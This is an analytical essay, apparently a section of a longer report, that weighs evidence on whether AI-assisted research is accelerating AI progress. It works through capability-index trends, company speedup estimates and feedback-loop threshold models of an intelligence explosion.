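|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4x | 3x | 12x | 16 |
| AI help speeds up algorithmic progress | 4x | 4x | 16x | 18 |
| The company buys more chips instead | 5.3x | 3x | 16x | 18 |
| Ideas get harder to find, and AI help makes up the difference | 4x | 3x | 12x | 16 |
| Ideas get harder to find, without AI help | 4x | 2x | 8x | 13.5 |

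If A grew 4x a year instead of 3x, algorithmic progress would be 26% faster (ln 4 / ln 3 is 1.26). But effective compute would double 4 times a year instead of 3.6, so overall progress would be only 12% faster. After a year, the ECI would be about 2 points higher. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next leading model is nearly 9 points wide, so nobody would notice the difference. AI could therefore be making a real contribution to research without visibly changing the trend.

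If the total rate of progress visibly changed, the cause would still be unclear, since buying more chips can raise the rate just as much as AI help can. Subtracting the growth in training compute only partly solves this problem, because companies also use their extra chips for experiments that lead to better algorithms. A steady rate would be equally ambiguous, since progress might have slowed to 8x a year without AI help.

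The conversion from ECI points to effective compute is also doubtful for earlier years. Before April 2024, the index rose by 8 points a year, which converts to only 3.4-fold annual growth in effective compute, less than the growth in physical compute alone. Algorithms surely didn't get worse, so a doubling of effective compute probably raised the index by fewer points then. If reasoning models increased the number of points per doubling, the index's yearly rise could have nearly doubled with little change in how fast physical compute grew or algorithms improved.

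### Anthropic's twofold test

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described AI progress as "drastically faster". That same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. The writer Ramez Naam concluded in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that AI capabilities had reached a higher level but weren't improving faster.

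These claims can be reconciled, because "drastically faster" has no fixed size and the system card sets a high threshold. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, doubling the pace means growing it 144-fold. With physical compute still growing fourfold, A would have to grow 36-fold. The acceleration also has to be caused by AI and last beyond one unusually good model. The 1.5x speedup that Anthropic estimates in the same system card is large but below the threshold. Naam's conclusion fits the industry's ECI trend since late 2024, but not a comparison with the years before it.

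METR's later estimates for Anthropic came closer to the threshold. They imply that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. But if AI accounts for 80% of the increase throughout METR's 95% interval, the true figure could be from 1.4 to 2.4, so Anthropic might have passed its own test or missed it by a wide margin.

Large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, might also explain the timing. In a late 2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that each company seems to have sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because agents weren't good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

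The public ECI scores partly support this. OpenAI's best models improved by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and about 16 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). Anthropic's improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. But Fable 5 was only half a point above the industry's trend line, so Anthropic was catching up with a frontier that was advancing no faster than before.

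The comment doesn't explain why the boost took so long to reach Anthropic, which released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which makes it less likely that Anthropic just spent more on reinforcement learning, although the company could have found better ways to do it. AI help may have allowed Anthropic to catch up with other companies, so their progress doesn't rule out a contribution from AI at Anthropic.

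The size of Anthropic's acceleration depends heavily on a few models. If the comparison ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the later pace falls from 22 points a year to 16. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph, which includes unreleased models, and finds that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. If the combination is right, part of the measured doubling came from a single advance, and the lasting increase in pace was nearer 60%.

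### A sharp change in pretraining

The most dramatic acceleration is in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies rarely publish this measure, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's results. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of their training data, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models have scored below 0.8.

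In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. AI systems were also taking on much more research in 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

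OpenAI attributes most of the speedup to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the speedup to OpenAI working out how to scale up pretraining after failing for about two years. This let OpenAI apply a backlog of ideas and use compute that it hadn't been able to use before. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", which seems right, because it accounts for both the slow years and the sudden change. If it is correct, the new pace may not last, since OpenAI can use up the backlog only once.

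The sevenfold change also didn't make capabilities improve anywhere near seven times faster. GPT-6 Astra was within two points of the existing ECI trend. Anthropic's response to OpenAI's data, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), explains that the two measures can diverge partly because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the scores Kaplan compared, which use Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

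| | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, capabilities rose by 22 points on the ECI with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but much less capable. The ECI rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, then stayed on trend in 2026 while pretraining improved rapidly. Different methods may have driven progress at different times, in which case an acceleration in any one of them is poor evidence that progress overall has sped up. Log-perplexity is also hard to convert into capability, because nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. OpenAI expects small improvements to matter more as models approach that limit.

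### Falling test gains and rising horizons

Some critics say AI progress is already slowing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that returns are diminishing. It reports that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

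No model can score above 100% on MMLU. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and its successors halve the number of errors every year. The scores would be 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the yearly gain would shrink from 20 points to 2.5 even though the error rate halves each year. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because most of its questions are of similar difficulty. The ECI largely avoids this problem by combining easy and hard tests. The best ECI score rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025.

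El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling loss as evidence that progress has never accelerated. He calculated the curve from the growth of training compute and a standard formula for how loss falls with compute. It would be smooth even if AI systems had begun to speed up research, because the calculation leaves out algorithmic progress.

Rising time horizons don't prove that AI is improving itself, though people who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes treat them as proof. METR's original paper found that horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to March 2025, when people did most of the research, so exponential growth is what ordinary progress looks like on this measure.

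The shorter doubling times since 2024 are better evidence, but they could also have occurred without faster research. Suppose a model has a fixed chance in each hour of a task of making a mistake it can't recover from. If that chance is 8%, the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 8.3 hours. If researchers reduce the chance by two percentage points a year, to 6%, 4% and 2%, the horizon rises to 11, 17 and 34 hours. It grows by 35% in the first year and doubles in the third, although the researchers achieve the same reduction every year. Real agents can recover from some of their mistakes, so this example is too simple to explain METR's data, but it shows how steady progress on reliability can shorten the horizon's doubling time.

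## Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

Test scores can rise faster for several reasons, and they can rise steadily even while the feedback loop is getting stronger. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated the strength of each link in the loop and multiplied the results. They concluded that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

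### Once around the loop

Suppose a company's AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Better systems do more research and help people do more, so research effort rises by some percentage. The extra effort improves algorithms by an amount that depends on the returns to research (r). If r is 1, 10% more effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency (A) by about 10%. Better algorithms then make the next models more capable. The loop amplifies the original improvement if those models gain more than one further point as a result, but the effect shrinks with each round if they gain less.

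The three links multiply, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Here ε_RC is the percentage change in research effort when capability rises by 1%, and ε_CA is the percentage change in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Economists call these elasticities.

The condition follows from adding up the two feedback loops in the Jones model. The direct effect of past discoveries is still 1 − β, but the effect of better AI researchers is now λ × ε_RC × ε_CA, and the total must exceed 1:

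(1 − β) + λ × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives the three-factor condition, since λ/β is r.

In the simplest model of a fully automated laboratory, research effort doubles whenever A does. The last two factors then multiply to 1, so r must exceed 1, the usual condition. If they multiply to less than 1, as they probably do while people still direct most of the research, r has to be higher than that.

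### 15% needed, 9% estimated

For the first factor, Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. For the third, they use 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. This matches the 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute, since 6.5 × ln 2 is about 4.5. They treat capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each additional point raises capability by the same proportion. A different capability scale would change the second and third factors but not their product.

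With these values, the second factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This is a continuously compounded rate, so each ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 17%. That matches the gain in algorithmic efficiency needed for one ECI point, because at an r of 1, research effort has to rise by at least as much as efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research about 17% more productive.

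Nobody has measured the second factor directly, so the economists estimated it roughly from about a year and a half of progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. The economists assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so one extra point of capability leads to only about half a point more.

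The economists think even 9% is too high, because staff very likely overestimated their uplift and the figure applies only to people's work, not to experiment compute. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by about 3% per point. With Ryan Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the increase is about 5% per point.

Other weaknesses in the estimate could raise or lower it, but not by much. The fourfold uplift comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap ends at a different model, Opus 4.8. A gap of 14 points would give 10%, and a gap of 18 points would give 8%. The starting point is also uncertain. In METR's survey, people recalled an uplift of 1.3x from the tools of March 2025, which would lower the estimate to 7%. METR's controlled trial found that AI slowed developers down at around that time, which would raise the estimate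 to about 10%.

### How firm is "not yet"?

The table shows the product of the three factors for other values of uplift and r. A product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the case of a fourfold uplift and an r of 1, and the rest were calculated from their formula.

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Extra research effort per point | Product if r = 1 | If r = 1.4 | If r = 1.8 |
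|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 6% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 4x | 9% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 6x | 11% | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| 12x | 16% | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.82 |

If r is 1, the conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold is fairly safe, because the uplift would have to be nearly 12x to reverse it. If r is 1.8, the threshold falls to about 9% per point, and a fourfold uplift is just enough to reach it. An r of 1.8 is within the 90% intervals of all three subfield estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21). If r could be anywhere in those intervals, the calibration can't rule out that the loop has already crossed the threshold.

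But those estimates measure research effort by the number of people who publish, while Cunningham and colleagues also count compute. In principle, adding only people should yield lower returns than adding both, but those estimates are higher because they count progress that also depended on more chips as the result of adding people.

If research effort includes compute, the fourfold uplift applies only to people's share of it, so the second factor is nearer 3% to 5% than 9%. If research effort means people alone, the full uplift applies, but r should be lower. Combining the full uplift with an r of 1.8 takes the number from each method that is more favourable to a strong feedback loop, so the "not yet" verdict is somewhat firmer than it appears from the table.

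Raising r can also lower the third factor. In the highest estimate for the whole training process, A grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which makes r 2.1. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute then grows 40-fold. The best ECI score has been rising by only about 15 points a year, so the third factor would be 15 / ln 40, or about 4.1, instead of 6.5. With a fourfold uplift, the product is 0.74. Leaving the third factor at 6.5 would wrongly put the product above the threshold, at 1.18. If r is high because research effort has grown slowly, the third factor stays the same, since the growth of research effort doesn't affect the estimate of effective compute.

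Another weakness of the third factor is that it is based on the effect of training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If many algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, better algorithms would do less for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Halving the third factor would double the threshold to about 31% per point.

### An average can hide the latest models

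Even if 9% is right on average, the latest point may have added much more than the first. A slightly better chatbot in early 2025 did little for an AI researcher, but a slightly better agent in 2026 may have let her delegate a whole experiment. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

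An average effect per point well below the 15% threshold doesn't mean the crossing is far off. Suppose, as an illustration, that the effect rose in a straight line from zero over the 16 points. With a fourfold uplift, the last point would add 17%, and the loop would have crossed the threshold about two points before the end. With a twofold uplift, the last point would add only 9%, but if the line continued, the effect would reach 15% about twelve points after Opus 4.8, or ten months later at 15 points a year.

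Anthropic's staff polls offer a rough check on the more recent effect. The reported uplift rose from about 4x in March 2026 to about 12x in October. At an r of 1, that threefold rise would meet the condition only if models improved by no more than seven ECI points over the same period. Anthropic's best public models have improved by 16 to 22 points a year since September 2025, depending on which model is used as the endpoint. That rate gives 9 to 13 points in seven months, or an effect of about 9% to 12% per point. So even these very generous reports imply a loop below the threshold, unless r is well above 1.

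The earlier jump in the polls, from 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview, exceeds the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart. But the polls surveyed different people, and the first group was very small, so sampling differences could easily explain the jump.

### What the growth in AI labour implies

A second way to estimate the response of research effort uses company spending. Better models make each AI researcher more productive, but this matters little if a company barely uses them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers:

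ε_RC = γ × S_K

S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers, and γ measures how an increase in their capability compares with running more copies of them. The estimate for γ, 0.15 to 0.3, is derived from a 2023 Epoch AI study of the trade-off between training a model for longer and using more compute to run it. At a γ of 0.3, a one-point increase in ECI is equivalent to having about 35% more AI researchers.

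By this method, if γ is 0.3 and r is 1, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers to meet the 15% threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The estimates of γ are old and combine studies of different tasks, but if they are roughly right, the loop was far below the threshold until recently.

Spending on AI labour has since grown extremely fast. The share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so it must have started at 1% or less. If AI labour went from 0.1% to 10% of research spending, for example, one ECI point would have added only 0.03% to research effort at the start of those six months and 3% at the end, which is still well below 15%.

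OpenAI's researchers took up agents quickly, according to other figures the company has published. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. AI labour is therefore no longer a negligible input, although a day of agent running time may not contribute as much as a day of a researcher's work.

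Spending could understate the value of AI labour. The cost-share method assumes that companies adjust their budgets until an extra dollar is equally useful wherever it is spent, but a company wouldn't change its spending 100-fold in six months if its old budget was already about right. OpenAI may have been spending far too little on agents and may still be catching up, so the method can't rule out a larger response of the kind staff report.

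Part of the speedup from AI-driven research comes from reassigning chips to run AI researchers, which a company can't do indefinitely. If AI labour already takes a tenth of research compute, its share can grow at most tenfold, and long before that it would take compute needed for experiments. Once that share stops growing, any further speedup would have to come from better models and algorithms or from more chips.

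### Feedback outside the calculation

Better methods of running models create another feedback loop, because they let the same chips support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for this loop and find that its strength adds to the main loop's, so the two together could cross the threshold even if neither does alone. They think this loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun study gained little from spending beyond a few thousand dollars. That evidence is already dated, since Claude Fable 5 kept finding improvements for more than a week in Prime Intellect's later tests.

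Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, creating another feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop, and outside investment still finances much of AI companies' spending. The calibration excludes the revenue loop, so the conclusion "not yet" applies only to research with a fixed supply of chips. Total progress could accelerate through investment even if the software loop stays below its threshold.

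The ECI may also be the wrong measure for the feedback loop, which depends on how good AI systems are at AI research. They may improve at this faster than at most other work because a computer can often check the results. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in such narrow skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster while progress in work that is harder to check stayed at its old pace.

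### Crossing the threshold without noticing

The reproduction number that Burtsev uses expresses the same balance:

k = χa / σ

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. In the Jones model, χa equals λ × ε_RC × ε_CA and σ equals β, so k is the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors. Their calibration implies a k of at most about 0.56. If half of the reported gain never reached the next model, perhaps because people couldn't review the code fast enough, k would be at most about 0.28.

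A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. When k is 0.56, a permanent increase in research staff eventually raises A about 2.3 times as much as it would without feedback (1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain an acceleration.

The reverse is also possible. Just above the threshold, Burtsev finds that a small lead over the previous trend grows at a yearly rate of about

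βg(k − 1) / (1 + βgkτ)

where g is the growth rate of A and τ is the delay before an improvement helps research. Suppose A triples each year (g = 1.1), β is 0.5 and the delay is six months. At a k of 1.1, the lead grows by about 4% a year and takes 16 years to double. At 1.5, it takes three and a half years. The lead would grow faster if k kept rising with each new model, but for some time nobody could distinguish it from the normal variation in test scores.

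The steady industry trend in the ECI is therefore weak evidence that k is below 1. Estimates of the strength of the links are better evidence, but Burtsev's scenarios don't provide them because their values are illustrative.

### Are newer systems nearing the threshold?

Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research hasn't reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so their judgement isn't independent evidence. In a note for METR, two of those economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

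There seems to be good evidence that the feedback loop is strengthening, because reported uplift and spending on AI labour have both risen quickly. How far the loop still is from the threshold is much less certain. If r is 1, a fourfold uplift puts it a little over halfway there, which can fairly be called "approaching". At the same r, a twofold uplift that applies to only a third of research effort puts it less than a tenth of the way there, and "approaching" would be a generous description.

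The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is also lower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion needs such acceleration, but an explosion would have to be far faster than the minimum that meets the threshold. A feedback loop that only just met it could take years to visibly speed up progress, and research could become harder before it did.

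## How far could an acceleration go before it faded?

If AI systems took over all AI research, progress might jump to a faster pace and then hold steady or slow down. It might instead keep speeding up, either for a while, until research became too hard, or until AI software came close to its physical limits. Forethought treats every acceleration as part of an S-curve, because the returns to research (r) must eventually fall below 1. In this view, an acceleration that stops early differs from one that runs to the limits only in how much algorithmic efficiency (A) grows before r falls below 1.

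### The path to infinity

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A in the Jones model is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is above β, the inverse of the growth rate falls by λ − β every year. A growth rate that starts at g therefore becomes infinite after

1 / (g(λ − β)) years

and A becomes infinite with it. The pace doubles halfway through this period and reaches ten times its starting level after nine-tenths of it. The table assumes that A triples each year at first (g = ln 3, or about 1.1) and that λ is 0.6.

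| | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles | after 4.6 years, with A up 1,000-fold | after 1.6 years, with A up 11-fold |
| Pace rises tenfold | after 8.2 years, with A up 10-billion-fold | after 2.9 years, with A up 3,300-fold |
| A becomes infinite | after 9.1 years | after 3.2 years |

These times assume that the pace doesn't change at the moment of automation, but automation might suddenly give a laboratory far more researchers. If its research effort rose tenfold, the pace would immediately rise about fourfold, and each time in the table would be a quarter as long. A would become infinite after 2.3 years at an r of 1.2, and after less than ten months at an r of 1.9. The required growth in A would stay the same, so progress would reach the same limits sooner.

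A jump in research effort can also matter a great deal when r is below 1 and the acceleration can't sustain itself. Suppose r is 0.8 and research effort rises tenfold. The pace of progress rises fourfold, then falls back to its old level over about four and a half years. In the first year, A still grows about 29-fold, which is slightly more than three years of progress at the old pace. This calculation assumes a tenfold rise in total research effort, though, and ten times as many AI researchers would raise total effort by much less than that if experiments were scarce.

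The infinity in the equation shows that the model stops applying before that date. In 1960, three researchers fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). The curve fit the past well but stopped working once people began to have fewer children. Chan and colleagues expect the equation for AI research to fail too, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. Economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

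### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of the central estimates for three subfields of AI. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the compute needed for training. The first nine doublings then take 17 months and raise the pace slightly more than tenfold.

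The calculation assumes that r stays constant, that research effort grows in proportion to A, and that the laboratory never runs short of compute or data. These assumptions probably make the estimate too fast. It is probably also too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's pace with no jump when research is automated, even though the same paper expects one company to be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

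The result also depends on the high λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries 2.6 times as frequent. Duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years instead of one and a half, and A would have to grow about a millionfold instead of 370-fold. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β, which is harder to estimate.

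Luck would also affect the timing. Li and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' values but replaced smooth progress with ideas that arrive at random. If each idea raises A by 1%, the model reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each idea doubles A, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. So if progress depended on a few large discoveries, even someone who knew λ and β exactly couldn't predict the date closely. Li and colleagues present these dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts of AI development.

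### The time between generations

In the Jones model, every improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that A's growth to infinity in a finite time depends on this assumption. In practice, a company has to build a better system and put it to work before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even a single day, then only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so A stays finite however large the improvements are.

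A can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, as they do in the fastest version of Good's series of machines. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite by any fixed date, even if each generation brings an enormous gain. If the times shrink only slightly faster, so that their total is finite, A can become infinite even though each generation adds less than the last.

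Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If A starts at 10 and each generation squares it, A goes to 100, 10,000 and then 100 million. The percentage gain keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. The Jones model cannot produce this kind of growth, because any acceleration that continues at a constant r above 1 takes A to infinity at a finite date. Ord considers it normal for faster-than-exponential growth to stay finite once a model includes generation times.

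He also thinks each generation could plausibly improve A by about the same proportion. Progress would then speed up as automation shortened the generation time, and settle at a fast, steady pace once that time reached its minimum. For example, if each generation raised A by 50% and the generation time fell from a year to a month, growth would rise from 1.5x a year to about 130x a year and then hold steady. Ord stresses that a steady pace can still be dangerously fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast as people could alone, a decade of advances would arrive every year.

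Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the Jones model, so that the AI workforce always runs on slightly old software. They prove that A then can't become infinite in finite time at any r, which supports Ord's point about infinity. But if r is above 1, the pace keeps rising instead of holding steady as Ord suggests, because a better workforce makes a larger improvement in each generation. With a three-month delay and the values from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A minimum generation time ends the acceleration only if the proportional gain per generation also stops growing, and nobody has measured whether it would.

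The delay substantially slows the acceleration in the early years. If progress ran at today's pace before automation, a numerical solution of the same equation puts the pace after 18 months at only about 2.5 times its starting level with the delay, compared with more than ten times without it. Three months is a realistic delay if each improvement has to wait for a frontier training run. A company could start using better tools around an existing model within days, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

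### How much room does software have?

Even a fast acceleration can't raise the pace much if r soon falls below 1. Suppose β rises by the same amount with each doubling of A until it equals λ, at which point r is 1. The table shows the peak pace as a multiple of the pace just after automation.

| Starting values | Peak if r reaches 1 after A grows 1,000-fold | Peak if r reaches 1 after A grows a millionfold |
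|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, λ = 0.6 | 1.4x | 2x |
| r = 1.9, λ = 0.6 | 2.7x | 7x |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (Chan and colleagues) | 3.8x | 15x |

If β keeps rising at the same rate, the pace then falls, and returns to its starting level after A has grown by the same factor again. When r is 1.2, the acceleration adds less than the immediate fourfold jump from a tenfold increase in research effort. So when r is close to 1, the size of the jump at automation may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

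In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how big a software-driven explosion could be. According to Forethought, they put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for limited experiment compute. They also needed to estimate how much more efficient software could become. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them says he interviewed people about ways to exceed the human brain's efficiency and how large the gains might be, and had others review the results. He calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the simulation should have allowed a much wider range of limits, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. Widening the range in both directions would also give more weight to limits close to current efficiency.

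Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes work by Davidson that suggests capabilities could leap a thousandfold in a year. If that means a thousandfold rise in A, it equals more than six years of progress at 3x a year. But Davidson also calls limited compute the strongest objection and says it could stop an explosion "fairly early on".

An explosion might also end well short of the limits of intelligence. Ord points out that the best possible neural network could be far worse than the best possible system using the same compute. The available training data may lack information that some skills require, and the first automated researchers may not be able to overcome these obstacles.

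Companies could also slow an acceleration by giving their AI researchers other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues find that moving a constant share of the workforce only delays the explosion in their model. With the values from Chan and colleagues, moving half makes the explosion take about 2.6 times as long. Steady exponential growth would require the share to keep rising, to 47% by the time A has grown tenfold and 85% by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

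### After software runs out

After a software acceleration fades, a slower acceleration could still follow, because AI systems could also design better chips and eventually build more of them. Forethought estimates that r is about 4 for chip technology, and well above 1 even after allowing for the limits of current methods. For chip production, robots building more robots would be enough to give an r of 1. Forethought expects r to be higher because the robots would probably improve robot technology too.

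| Feedback loops | Chance of accelerating progress, in Forethought's judgement |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

These probabilities assume full automation and no regulation or other human bottlenecks, and Forethought calls the note containing them rough. They concern whether progress would accelerate, not how quickly. Chip production has the highest probability of accelerating, but it requires factories, so its acceleration could take much longer to affect AI progress.

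Tadepalli's 49% looks similar to Forethought's 50% for software but is based on a stricter test. It is the share of his simulations in which the growth rate keeps rising indefinitely, in a model without physical limits. A large acceleration that later faded would not count toward the 49%, even if it compressed many years of progress into one.

### Forecasts of speed and of autonomy

In METR's 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given about a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

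These forecasts are compatible, because METR asked about speed while Clark's forecast is about autonomy, and either could come without the other. A threefold pace doesn't require r to be above 1, because a single jump in research effort could be enough. If Clark is right about the date, the pace after 2028 would still depend on how much research effort jumped, how long each generation took, and how much room for improvement remained.

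The survey also came before METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate would be a good reason to raise the 2025 probabilities, but by less than it first appears, because the pace at which the industry's best models improve has barely changed since late 2024.

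## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The table lists measurements that could settle the dispute. AI systems writing more code, scoring higher on tests and taking on more research would not settle it, because all of this would happen if either view were right.

| Measurement | Points to acceleration | Points to diminishing returns | Points to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hours for a further 1% gain | Rise by less than about 50% each time A doubles | Rise by more than that | Rise by an unknown amount |
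| Pace of algorithmic progress once compute growth slows | Holds up for years, or rises | Falls towards the growth of the remaining inputs | Test scores rise more slowly |
| Extra discoveries from doubling researchers on fixed compute | Outweigh the added difficulty after each doubling of A | Fall short of it | Some gain, with β unknown |
| AI's share of useful ideas | Rises, and the same people and chips yield ever faster progress | Nears 100% with no rise in the pace | Rises while people still supply essential ideas |
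| Agents' gains from larger budgets | Each new model keeps improving where the last one stalled | New models stall at about the same point | One model stalls, or beats people on a small budget |

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the research hours needed per gain don't rise too fast. If λ is 0.6, the larger AI workforce that comes with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (A) can offset a rise of up to 52% in those hours. If A grew ninefold, the hours per gain would triple at a β of 0.5, where progress accelerates, and rise more than fivefold at a β of 0.75, where it slows. A company might be able to detect this difference in its project records, but it would have to allow for duplicated work, which would multiply the hours per gain by a further 2.4 if research effort also grew ninefold.

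Compute growth may slow, which would provide a natural experiment. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. On either view, a slowdown in compute growth would make models improve more slowly, because training compute contributes directly to capability. On the round figures used earlier, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 16, even if A kept tripling.

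The growth of A would be more informative. Suppose staff kept doubling each year while compute, which makes up two-thirds of research effort, stayed constant. With a return to research (r) of 1, those inputs could eventually support growth in A of only 1.26x a year. If A was still tripling each year several years later, AI systems doing research would probably account for the difference. Fast growth over a shorter period would prove little, because it could come from a backlog of ideas.

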